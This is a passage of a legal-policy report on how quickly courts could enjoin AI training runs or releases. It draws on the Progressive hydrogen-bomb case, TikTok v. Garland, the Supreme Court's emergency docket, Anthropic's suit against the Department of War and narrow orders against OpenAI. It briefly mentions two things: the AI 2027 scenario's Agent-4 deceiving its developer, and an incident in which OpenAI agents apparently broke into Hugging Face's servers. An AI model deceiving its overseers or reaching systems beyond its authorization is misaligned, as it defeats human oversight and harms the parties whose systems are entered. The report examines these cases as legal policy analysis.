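The injunction bound only The Progressive, its editors and Morland. Many other people understood the subject, and some of them learned more from the lawsuit. On April 25 scientists at Argonne wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government's affidavits had in effect confirmed Morland's design. Before the affidavits, a foreign reader could not have been sure it was right. In June the Daily Californian, a student newspaper in Berkeley, published the scientists' letter.

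Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer in California, collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. On August 27 he wrote a letter to Senator Charles Percy that described how much he had worked out from public sources and included his own bomb design. He had never seen Morland's article. He also sent copies to several newspapers. In September the government obtained a temporary restraining order to stop the Daily Californian from printing the letter, but the Madison Press Connection, a newspaper in the same city as The Progressive, published it on September 16.

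The government then gave up both cases because it could no longer prevent the disclosure. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, 1979) records the dismissal on October 1. The magazine printed Morland's article in its November issue. No higher court decided whether Warren had been right. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent for judges who deal with classified information, though a trial judge's opinion does not bind other judges.

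| Step | Pentagon Papers, days after the TRO | Hydrogen bomb article, days after the TRO |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge rules on an injunction | 4 for the Times, refused | 17, granted |
| Appeals court rules on the injunction | 8 | Never; hearing set for day 185 |
| Supreme Court acts | 15, ends the restraints | 115, refuses to speed up the appeal |
| Another newspaper publishes related secrets | 7 at the latest | 191 for Hansen's letter |
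| Case ends | 15 | 206 |

Warren's orders held for 191 days before Hansen's letter appeared, which is longer than any period that *AI 2027* gives dates for. The orders gained the government a few months but failed to keep the design secret, and the lawsuit helped to spread it.

### A secret document and a training run

Publishing a model's weights would raise much the same difficulties as publishing Morland's article, and experts would again disagree about how much publication helped a dangerous user. A developer would probably also claim that weights are speech, like a scientific paper. If a judge agreed, the plaintiff might have to overcome the presumption against prior restraints, which would be very difficult without a statute like the Atomic Energy Act.

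Training a model looks much more like conduct. A company running chips in a data center isn't communicating with anyone, so a judge would probably treat an order to stop as an ordinary injunction against a business. White noted in a footnote to his 1971 opinion that federal agencies routinely order companies to stop unfair labor and trade practices, even when this limits what the companies may say or write. The developer could reply that it trains the model in order to publish its answers, but newspapers also operate in order to publish, and they must still obey fire and labor laws. The reply would be stronger if the order targeted what the model was going to say.

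A training run is also harder to move out of a court's reach than a document. Anyone with a photocopier could reproduce the Pentagon Papers. Hansen needed only libraries and spare time to write his letter, and no one could check how many people had read it. A frontier training run needs an enormous number of chips and a great deal of power, so a hobbyist could not finish one that a judge had stopped. The chips are usually at sites that the government can find, and inspectors could check whether they were running.

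But the order would not bind the company's competitors, who would probably know most of the same methods, since researchers publish papers and change jobs. The order would then gain only as much time as the company's lead, which is about two months for OpenBrain in *AI 2027*.

Warren could also forbid a few technical passages and leave the rest of Morland's article alone. A training run may be harder to divide, because the same training can improve a model's medical research and its skill at hacking. A judge could still forbid particular stages, such as practice on hacking tasks, or let training continue but forbid the company to use the resulting model. Such an order would burden the developer less than a ban on the whole run and would be easier to defend on appeal.

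A case about a training run would also differ in who held the secret information. In the hydrogen bomb case, the government knew how the bomb worked and could show Warren what the article revealed. Morland and his editors refused security clearances, which would have restricted what they could publish, so they could not see the secret evidence against them. Their lawyers had clearances but could not tell them what was in it. In a case about a training run, the developer would know far more than the plaintiff or the judge, and might well know more than the government.

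Once training ends, the model is a file that a thief or an employee could copy, so a judge would face the same problem Warren did. An order against a training run is therefore more likely to hold than one against releasing the finished model, but the plaintiff has to request it before anyone can test that model.

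## The TikTok case and the Supreme Court's emergency docket

Congress set the deadline in the TikTok case, whereas the judges in both 1970s cases had to decide for themselves how long they could take. A law that President Biden signed on April 24, 2024, gave the video app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell its American operations. If it did not, companies in the United States could no longer legally distribute, maintain or update the app from January 19, 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, two days before the deadline. The new president then declined to enforce the law, and TikTok kept running.

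### From the law to the deadline

Most of the dates in the table come from the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) and SCOTUSblog's docket for *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*. PacerMonitor's *TikTok Inc., et al v. Merrick Garland* (2024) gives the date of the petition that opened the case.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Law signed to petition in the D.C. Circuit | April 24 to May 7, 2024 | 13 |
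| Petition to argument | May 7 to September 16 | 132 |
| Argument to ruling | September 16 to December 6 | 81 |
| Ruling to Supreme Court application | December 6 to December 16 | 10 |
| Application to the order setting argument | December 16 to December 18 | 2 |
| That order to argument | December 18 to January 10, 2025 | 23 |
| Argument to decision | January 10 to January 17 | 7 |
| Decision to deadline | January 17 to January 19 | 2 |

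The law sent challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, which saved the time a trial court would have taken. Ten days after TikTok filed, both sides asked for a ruling by December 6, so that the loser would still have time to go to the Supreme Court. The judges ruled for the government on that day. On December 9, TikTok asked them to block the law while it appealed, and requested an answer within a week (*Petitioners Emergency Motion for Injunction*, 2024). The court refused four days later (*TikTok Inc. v. Merrick Garland*, 2024).

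The appeals court took 213 of the 270 days and the Supreme Court took 32. TikTok had asked the justices to block the law temporarily, but they agreed to decide the whole case instead. Both sides filed their opening briefs on December 27 and their replies on January 3, and the Court set aside two hours for argument. In *Nken*, the justices took five and a half months from application to full decision.

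The justices could move this quickly partly because the lawyers had already argued the same points for seven months and the D.C. Circuit had written a detailed opinion. An appeal from an emergency order against an AI developer might reach them a week after the lawsuit began, with almost no record. Even 32 days is longer than the shortest version of the window after the leak in *AI 2027*, which is 31 days.

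### What the justices could decide in a month

The Supreme Court wrote that it should be cautious because the case involved new technologies with "transformative capabilities," and more cautious because it had little time. Justice Gorsuch complained that the Court had only "a fortnight" after the last briefs to decide the case, and he described his own observations as tentative. The Court limited its ruling to TikTok and to one justification for the law, keeping China from collecting Americans' data.

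The Court also set aside the government's classified evidence, which TikTok's lawyers had not seen. Gorsuch welcomed this because a party usually has the right to see the evidence against it and answer it. In a dispute about a model's hacking ability, the best tests might be classified, and a court that followed the same approach would have to decide the case without them.

The government won largely because Congress had already made the prediction the law depended on. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its users' data. The Court replied that judges owe substantial deference to Congress's predictions, and that the government needed only a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, even if China had not yet used TikTok to get data. A plaintiff under *Winter*, by contrast, must persuade a judge that irreparable harm is likely.

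President Trump had tried to restrict TikTok in 2020 without such a law. Federal judges blocked those restrictions before they took effect because they went beyond what the emergency-powers statute he relied on allowed. A federal law against training certain kinds of models would probably help the government as the 2024 law did. Without one, a plaintiff has to prove the danger in court within days.

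### A ruling the president did not enforce

Biden had said he would not enforce the January 19 deadline because he was leaving office the next day (Fitzhenry, 2025, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*). Trump had asked the justices to delay the ban, but their opinion does not mention his request (Free Speech Center, *TikTok v. Garland*). TikTok shut down in the United States that weekend but came back before many users noticed (Wiggin and Dana, 2025, *Supreme Court Update*).

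On January 20 Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended the pause repeatedly, and ByteDance kept control of TikTok's American business until a group of investors took over most of it in January 2026, a year after the deadline. The law allowed only one extension, of at most 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was making progress.

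The Supreme Court's decision could not prevent any of this because it did not order anyone to do anything. It rejected TikTok's challenge, which left the attorney general free to seek heavy fines from companies that broke the law. The attorney general did not seek them, but this put nobody in contempt of court. Anyone else who wanted the law enforced would have needed standing to sue, and judges very rarely force the government to bring a case.

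A plaintiff who wins an injunction can ask the judge for daily fines if the defendant disobeys. A state that won an injunction against a frontier developer could do this even if the president sided with the company. The president could still obstruct enforcement, since the marshals who enforce federal judges' orders work for the Justice Department. But a law that only the attorney general can enforce depends entirely on the president. A president who works closely with the developer, as in *AI 2027*, might well choose not to enforce a ban on training. Congress could reduce this risk by also letting states sue under the law.

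### How long emergency applications take

TikTok waited longer than most emergency applicants, but it got a final decision, while they usually get a temporary one. Davis (2026), in *Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*, counted 55 substantive applications in the year to October 5, 2025, excluding requests to stop executions and requests that one justice had already refused. The median time from application to ruling was 22 days, with a range of 1 to 85. Davis left TikTok and *CASA* out of these figures because the Court heard argument in both.

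The one-day ruling came in January 2025, when the justices refused to stop Trump's sentencing, due the next morning, in a New York criminal case. They took longest, between 79 and 85 days each, to refuse eight applications against a federal rule on power-plant emissions. In the same year they refused 14 other substantive applications in about 18 days on average.

Part of the wait is time for the other side to respond. Davis reports in *Is the emergency docket really for emergencies?* that the justices have asked for a response in 96 percent of substantive applications since 2022. Disputes about business and economic regulation took longest, at 51 days on average. A developer's appeal might fall into that category, but the power-plant cases probably account for much of that average.

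The Court moves much faster when it knows exactly when the harm will occur. Davis found that the justices decided most death-penalty applications within 24 hours. An AI developer's announced release date would give them a similar deadline, but a case about a training run could easily take the usual three weeks.

The median also leaves out temporary orders issued before the ruling. Davis counts *A.A.R.P.* as a 28-day case, although the justices halted the deportations overnight. In May 2026 the appeals court for Texas and Louisiana restricted access to the abortion drug mifepristone by mail. Justice Alito suspended that ruling three days later with an administrative stay, according to the National Constitution Center's *The Supreme Court's emergency docket steadily draws more attention*.

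Other counts include different kinds of application, so their figures differ widely. Supreme Court Report's *Emergency Applications* includes rulings by single justices, who reject many weak requests on their own. Vladeck's *255. Closing the Book on OT2025* (2026) counts only rulings by the full Court but includes those about executions.

| Count | Applications or rulings | Median days | Requests granted |
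|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, 2024–25 | 55 substantive applications, 6 of them deferred for argument | 22 | About half of those decided |
| Supreme Court Report, 2024–25 | 232 requests for interim relief | 12 | 7 percent |
| Supreme Court Report, 2025–26 | 257 requests for interim relief | 14 | 8 percent |
| Vladeck, 2025–26 | 133 full-Court rulings, 46 of them about executions | Not given | 21 |

### Who asks, and who wins

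The Trump administration filed 27 of Davis's 55 applications, private parties filed 19, and states filed 9. The Court ruled for the administration in 19 of its 21 cases with a clear outcome, nearly always by suspending a lower court's order. By subtraction, the other applicants won 7 times and lost 20. The administration's cases also moved faster, averaging 21 days.

The government filed its 41st emergency application of Trump's second term with the Supreme Court on September 28, 2026, according to *Trump leans on SCOTUS shadow docket more than Biden, Obama and Bush* (Walker, 2026). The Biden administration filed 19 in four years, and the Bush and Obama administrations together filed eight in sixteen years. By October 1, 2026, Trump had won 24 of 32 emergency cases, according to figures from the former prosecutor James Zirin in IBTimes UK's *Former Prosecutor Warns Supreme Court Will Face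 New Democratic House Check* (2026).

These figures are a poor guide to how an AI developer would do. The government wins so often partly because it chooses which losses to take to the Supreme Court, and the justices may see any limit on a president's policies as a serious harm. A company asking the Court to lift an order against its training run would be in the group that usually loses. Its chances would probably improve if the Justice Department supported it, for instance because the company did defense work.

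In one of the government's recent wins, the Supreme Court took five days to suspend a trial judge's order that an appeals court had largely upheld less than two weeks earlier. The case, *Department of Homeland Security v. D.V.D.*, concerns deportations to countries other than the ones named in people's removal orders. The government applied on September 24, 2026, and Justice Jackson gave the other side until 4 p.m. on September 28 to respond, according to RadarOnline's *Justice Jackson Warns SCOTUS Emergency Docket Could Become 'End-Run' Around Lower Courts* (2026). The full Court suspended the order the next day without explanation, as Vladeck reports.

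### *Trump v. CASA* and people who did not sue

*Trump v. CASA* also began as an emergency application but took much longer than the TikTok case. In January 2025 Trump ordered the government to stop recognizing the citizenship of some children born in the United States, including those whose parents were in the country illegally. Judges in Maryland, Massachusetts and Washington State issued injunctions that blocked the policy nationwide. On March 13 the government asked the Supreme Court to narrow the injunctions to cover only the people and groups who had sued.

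In *CASA*, the justices took 35 days to schedule an argument, compared with two in the TikTok case. They heard it on May 15 and ruled 6–3 for the government on June 27, 106 days after the application. They had less reason to hurry because the injunctions kept the old rule in place in the meantime, whereas the TikTok law would have taken effect automatically. An AI developer under an injunction would be in the government's position in *CASA*, losing something every day until the Court ruled. If the trial judge had refused the injunction, the plaintiff would need the justices to hurry instead.

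The majority held that federal judges probably have no power to issue a universal injunction, which protects everyone a policy affects, whether or not they sued. It did not decide whether Trump's citizenship policy was lawful, though according to Zirin he later lost on that question. Justice Barrett reasoned that judges' power to issue injunctions comes from a 1789 law, which allows only the kinds of relief that English courts gave at the time. A judge can order whatever the plaintiffs need for complete relief, but cannot go further just to help others. The dissenters objected that the government could now apply an illegal policy to anyone who had not managed to sue. People can still bring a class action, as the Venezuelan detainees did.

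*CASA* does not forbid an order halting a company's training run merely because the order would incidentally protect the whole public. In the citizenship dispute, a judge could protect the plaintiffs separately, because the government could recognize one child's citizenship and refuse another's. Barrett contrasted this with a person who sues a neighbor for playing loud music at night. The judge can only order the neighbor to turn the music down, which also benefits everyone else on the street. Similarly, a judge can't halt a training run for one plaintiff and let it continue for everyone else.

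The developer could still use *CASA* to argue for a narrower order. If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI in July 2026, an order keeping OpenAI's agents off Hugging Face's servers might have given Hugging Face complete relief while training continued. A plaintiff who fears that a model could kill everyone needs the training to stop, but would have more trouble showing standing than Hugging Face. *CASA* therefore makes it harder to use a small, easily proven injury to get a very broad order.

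The ruling interprets a law about federal courts, so it does not bind state judges who apply their own states' rules. A state attorney general who sues in state court on the public's behalf would largely avoid the problem.

### Deciding on short briefs

The best argument for quick rulings is that a slow one can be useless. If the justices had waited for ordinary briefs in *A.A.R.P.*, the detainees could have been in El Salvador before the briefs arrived. The government has a similar argument when it is under a court order. A Justice Department spokesperson told Walker that without quick rulings, lawsuits could tie up any administration's priorities for years.

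Justice Kavanaugh argued in a separate opinion in *CASA* that someone has to decide whether a major new policy applies during the years before a final ruling, and that people could reasonably expect the Supreme Court to do so for the whole country. CBS News reported that no other justice joined him. His view makes sense for disputes that many judges would otherwise decide differently, but it is less persuasive when one judge has restrained one company, because there are no conflicting orders to settle.

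Critics reply that these temporary rulings are often permanent in practice. The Congressional Research Service report *The “Interim Docket” or “Shadow Docket”* notes that a decision on interim relief may be the last one that matters, because later relief may come too late to help. For example, if the justices lifted an order against publishing a model's weights, a later ruling could not undo the release once the weights were out.

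The number of these rulings makes the criticism more serious. In the term that ended in October 2025, the Court issued 63 emergency orders and 56 decisions in argued cases, according to ProPublica's *Most Supreme Court rulings are secretive votes with little justification* (2026). It was the first time in at least two decades that emergency orders outnumbered decisions in argued cases. Justice Jackson has criticized the system as a "fast pass" that lets some parties skip the lower courts.

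Many of the orders also come without reasons. Davis found written opinions in only 31 percent of the substantive cases in 2024–25. It is hard for lower-court judges to follow a decision without knowing why the justices made it. Yet the Court has told them to follow its emergency rulings in similar cases, according to NewsNation's *Trump notches winning streak in Supreme Court emergency docket deluge*, and Gorsuch and Kavanaugh have rebuked judges who, in their view, did not.

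Lack of time is a weak excuse for not explaining emergency orders. In Davis's figures for 2016 to 2025, cases with written opinions took 21 days on average, and cases without them took 26. The justices may write mostly when they agree quickly, so the comparison doesn't prove that writing adds no time. But a paragraph of reasons would rarely add more than a few hours, and the TikTok case shows that the justices can hear oral argument and write full opinions within about a month when they know the deadline.

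In a dispute over AI, even a one-paragraph explanation from the Supreme Court could save weeks. The trial judge in *Winter* could rewrite the sonar injunction because the appeals court had said what was wrong with it. If the Supreme Court suspended an order against a training run without explanation, the trial judge would not know whether to narrow the order, ask for better evidence or conclude that the plaintiff had no standing. The developer could keep training while the judge tried to work this out.

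## Anthropic against the Department of War: a frontier developer wins an injunction in 17 days

In March 2026 Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, sued the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic wanted the court to lift the government's order that federal agencies and military contractors stop dealing with the company. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. In a parallel case, the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic emergency help in April and ruled for the government in September.

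### How the contract talks collapsed

Most of the dates up to the injunction come from *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which Lin wrote for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Department of War asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. It said Claude was not yet safe for either.

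On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to drop both exceptions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the exceptions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second implies that the military needs it.

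Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and neither man cited a law.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received two letters about it the next day. One relied on a 2011 procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) and the other on a 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713). On March 9, Anthropic challenged the first letter and the two social media posts in San Francisco, and the second letter in the D.C. Circuit.

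### Why the TRO motion became a preliminary-injunction motion

Anthropic asked Lin for a TRO or a preliminary injunction and attached 27 exhibits and sworn statements from five witnesses. The government's response was originally due in two days. On March 10 Lin held a 21-minute video conference, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. She decided to consider a preliminary injunction without first ruling on a TRO, because she wanted a fuller record and thought the government needed time to respond. She gave the government until March 17 to file its brief and Anthropic until March 20 to reply, and set the hearing for March 24.

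This was probably the right choice. Anthropic was losing business every week, but no single event was about to make a ruling useless, as the takeoff of the deportation flights had threatened to do. A TRO would also have expired within weeks, and Lin would have had to hear the same arguments again.

The wait also improved Anthropic's case. The government submitted a memo with its March 17 brief that Anthropic had never seen. Its author was Emil Michael, an under secretary who had led much of the negotiation. Michael wrote that the company could secretly corrupt Claude's training data and that the department would depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also wrote that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". That phrase became some of the best evidence that the government was punishing the company for its speech, and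 Lin would not have had it if she had ruled on March 11.

Anthropic answered with two more sworn statements. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its government business, swore that once Claude is running on the department's classified systems, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down. Michael filed another statement before the hearing but did not dispute this. In court, the government's lawyer said he did not know of any way for Anthropic to update its products without the department's consent, and that the department was doing an audit to find out.

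The lawyer also agreed that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When Lin asked why Hegseth had posted it, the lawyer said he didn't know. The government still refused to accept an order against the ban.

By then Lin also had briefs from outsiders, including Microsoft, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. After the hearing, she let both sides add evidence about which agencies used Claude, and she ruled two days later.

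### The national-security argument and Lin's answer

The government said that the military must be able to trust its suppliers and that Anthropic had destroyed that trust by trying to dictate policy. The government's lawyer warned of "future sabotage" through changes to the software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. The last point is the government's strongest, because a commander would not want to have to call a company during an operation.

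Lin accepted that the department could stop using Claude whenever it liked, and she did not decide whether the limits were wise. She asked why the government had gone so much further. If it feared for the chain of command, it could have changed suppliers. Instead, it banned Claude from every agency. Her example was the National Endowment for the Arts, which might have wanted to use Claude to help design a website. She inferred that the government meant to punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which the First Amendment forbids.

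She also found that the designation probably broke the 2011 law, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. A supplier that openly insists on limits in its contract is not acting like a saboteur. The law also required Hegseth to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and the department never explained in its papers which ones it had considered. Anthropic had also received no notice or chance to respond before the government acted.

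Lin could do this without knowing much about AI or military planning, because she only had to compare the government's stated reason with the measures it took. That comparison would be less useful against a narrow measure. If the government had banned Claude only from weapons systems, she would have had to judge how dangerous that use was, and she would probably have deferred to the department.

Even the preliminary injunction was fairly modest. Lin (2026) restored the position of February 27 and said the department did not have to use Claude. She put the order on hold for seven days so that the government could seek a stay from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The measures announced on February 27 therefore remained in force for 34 days. By the time she ruled, the Treasury had announced it was dropping Claude, more than 100 business customers had contacted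 Anthropic with worries, and deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled.

### The D.C. Circuit and the Ninth Circuit

The table counts days from March 9. The dates in Washington come mainly from the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date in 2026 | Days after filing | Court | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 11 | 2 | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asks for an emergency stay of the designation |
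| March 24 | 15 | San Francisco | Lin hears the preliminary-injunction motion |
| March 26 | 17 | San Francisco | She grants the injunction |
| April 2 | 24 | Ninth Circuit | The government appeals as the seven-day hold ends |
| April 8 | 30 | D.C. Circuit | Three judges refuse the stay but speed up the case |
| April 27 | 49 | Ninth Circuit | The court puts the appeal on hold at the government's request |
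| May 19 | 71 | D.C. Circuit | The judges hear argument |
| August 27 | 171 | San Francisco | Lin rules for Anthropic on the whole case |
| September 25 | 200 | D.C. Circuit | The judges rule 2–1 for the government |
| October 13 | 218 | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asks for a rehearing, including by the full court |
| November 18 | 254 | D.C. Circuit | The government opposes the request |

The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to rule on the emergency motion, 11 more than Lin needed, though it held no hearing and wrote four pages compared with her 43. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, against having to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. Lin had found that the measures as a whole would cripple Anthropic.

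The April order shows why deference appeals to judges who must rule quickly. Like the Supreme Court in *Winter* and Judge Warren in the hydrogen bomb case, the judges could compare the possible harms, here a company's lost money and a risk to soldiers, without finding out whether Claude was dangerous. That comparison favors the government in almost any wartime case. The designation has now lasted far longer than the emergency stage of the case.

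In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motives. He thought the department could reasonably fear that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

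By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could change the military's version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Henderson replied that Congress was worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, and that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's terms or risk being called a security threat (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

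The different wording of the two laws explains part of the split. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that Katsas and Rao said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But the courts disagreed on the Constitution. Lin found retaliation, while the majority thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Michael's complaint about the press makes the majority's explanation hard to accept in full. Lin also thought Anthropic should have had notice before the designation, while the majority thought prompt notice and a chance to contest it afterwards were enough.

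*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer 2026), a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to stop buying Claude, which Lin had always allowed, but it does not explain why other agencies had to stop as well.

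In practice, the two rulings can both stand. The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, while the rest of the government can use it. This is still a serious loss for Anthropic, because it had to defeat both designations to work for the military again.

The Ninth Circuit appeal remains on hold until the Washington case ends. The government asked for that pause, which suggests that it could tolerate Lin's injunction as long as the other designation survived. On November 20, with the rehearing request still undecided, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full D.C. Circuit would probably take the case. He noted that it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

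### What would be harder in an AI crisis

Lin's injunction took effect 24 days after Anthropic sued, within even the shortest version of the window after the leak in *AI 2027*. But she had an easier case than a judge would have in that story. Almost everything she needed was in two social media posts, a few letters and a memo, and nobody had to test a model. The main technical question was whether Anthropic could change Claude after delivery, and the government did not contest the company's answer. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain would certainly contest a claim that Agent-4 was deceiving it.

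The harm to Anthropic was also commercial and reputational, and it grew week by week, so Lin could take 17 days and still prevent most of it. A 17-day wait would probably be too long to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. Anthropic could also show standing easily, because the president and Hegseth had named it in their posts.

Lin's order was also easy to carry out because it only required officials not to enforce certain measures, whereas an order against a training run would need inspectors.

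### Orders that free a developer

Anthropic's case shows that a judge can stop the government from restricting an AI company, whereas discussions of courts and AI danger tend to picture a judge stopping the company. Suppose officials learned that a training run was dangerous and halted it with a social media post. The developer would sue at once. At OpenBrain's speed in September 2027, a 24-day halt would make it lose as much progress as people make in more than three years without AI. If the officials had cited no law, given no notice and insulted the company in public, a judge could lift the halt for much the same reasons Lin gave, even if the danger was real.

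Officials could make a halt much harder to overturn by relying on a specific statute, recording the technical evidence and explaining why nothing milder would work. The designation under the 2018 law was still in force 254 days after Anthropic challenged it, longer than any dated decision window in *AI 2027*.

A court order that protects a developer can also help safety. The government objected to limits that Anthropic had adopted because it thought Claude was unreliable, and Hegseth had threatened to override them by force of law. A company that paused a dangerous project might face similar pressure from a government that wanted the model, and an injunction could give it time to resist. Courts may need to restrain the same company on another occasion, and later in 2026 plaintiffs asked them to restrain Anthropic.

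A seven-day hold like Lin's would be useful in such cases. If a judge wrongly lifted a halt on a training run, the developer could finish the model before a higher court had read the briefs. A short hold would keep the run stopped while the government asked for a stay. Judges don't have to grant a hold, and Lin refused the government's request for another seven days when she made her final ruling in August.

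## Narrow orders against AI companies: one user account, product names and song lyrics

Eighteen days after Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic, Judge Harold Kahn of the state court in San Francisco ordered OpenAI to keep one man out of ChatGPT for about three weeks, because his former girlfriend said he had used the chatbot to stalk her. Federal judges in northern California have also stopped OpenAI from using two product names, and one of those judges refused to stop Anthropic from training on song lyrics. All of these plaintiffs asked for far less than a ban on new models, which others requested later in 2026.

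### The stalker's ChatGPT account

The plaintiff sued as Jane Doe. Most of the details here are her side, taken from *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for (1) a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), filed by her lawyers at Edelson PC. She says that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT heavily for months and came to believe that he had cured sleep apnea. She also says that ChatGPT wrote dozens of false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and clients.

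In August 2025 OpenAI's safety system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons", and the company banned him. It rejected his appeal, but the next day it restored the account and apologized. Doe reported him to OpenAI in November, and the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no action that she could see. Police arrested him in January 2026 over alleged bomb threats and an assault with a deadly weapon. A criminal court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. On April 8 it ordered his release because the state had been too slow to move him there from jail.

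Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI that day, sued on April 9 and applied for a TRO on April 10. Kahn heard the application on Monday, April 13, and ruled the same day. California courts call such an application ex parte even though OpenAI had four days' notice and its lawyers argued against the order.

OpenAI had already suspended the account. It said it first learned of the situation on April 8 and suspended the account that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), but Doe had reported the man five months earlier. Her lawyers say OpenAI agreed to the suspension only on April 9, after they told it about the motion. Either way, Doe needed a judge only to stop OpenAI from restoring the account, as it had in August.

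Kahn's order kept the account suspended until May 6, when he was due to consider a preliminary injunction. It also gave OpenAI four days to hand over the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers. Doe had asked for more, including warnings to the police and other possible victims, and an alert whenever the man tried to log in. News reports mention only the suspension and the logs, so Kahn probably did not grant the rest. News outlets do not seem to have reported how the May 6 hearing ended.

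After the ruling, OpenAI could no longer restore the account without risking contempt of court. If a developer had voluntarily paused a training run, a plaintiff could ask for the same kind of order to keep it paused, though this would cost the developer far more than keeping one user out. The deadline for the logs could also be useful. After the Hugging Face break-in, the public waited 37 days for METR's independent account, whereas Doe's lawyers were due to get their evidence within a week of applying. However, they had asked only for one man's chats, a much smaller request than the records of hundreds of agents.

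The order also affected someone who took no part in the case. OpenAI argued that shutting the man out of ChatGPT for every purpose would restrict too much speech, citing *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) agrees that this raises serious First Amendment concerns, because the court did not hear from the man himself. OpenAI could have banned him itself without raising those concerns. The objection seems fairly weak against a three-week suspension after alleged death threats, but it would be much stronger against a permanent court-ordered ban. An order to take a whole model offline would affect millions of users who had no say in the case.

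### Two product names

The start-up IYO is developing an "audio computer" that people talk to instead of looking at a screen. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying io Products, a hardware company founded by former Apple designer Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion. IYO sued over the name and asked for a TRO on June 9, according to The Fashion Law's *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc. (3:25-cv-04861)*. Judge Trina Thompson granted it 11 days later. OpenAI soon removed the announcement and a promotional video from its website, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported in *OpenAI embarrassingly pulls Jony Ive video, io announcement due to trademark suit* (2025).

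OpenAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit's *Memorandum* (2025) upheld the order on December 3. The judges could hear the appeal because Thompson's order, like the one in *Sampson v. Murray*, had followed a hearing and outlasted the limit for a TRO. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was premature because it would not release a device for at least a year. The judges disagreed because io already had a working prototype and planned to release a competing product in 2026, which made the infringement close enough for the lawsuit to proceed. They also thought the video might count as an infringing advertisement.

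This part of the ruling could help someone who sues over a model that is still in training, provided the developer has announced what it plans to release. But the judges could easily compare the two names, which differ by one letter and sound the same, and IYO's chief executive and investors had sworn that OpenAI's launch was endangering IYO's fundraising.

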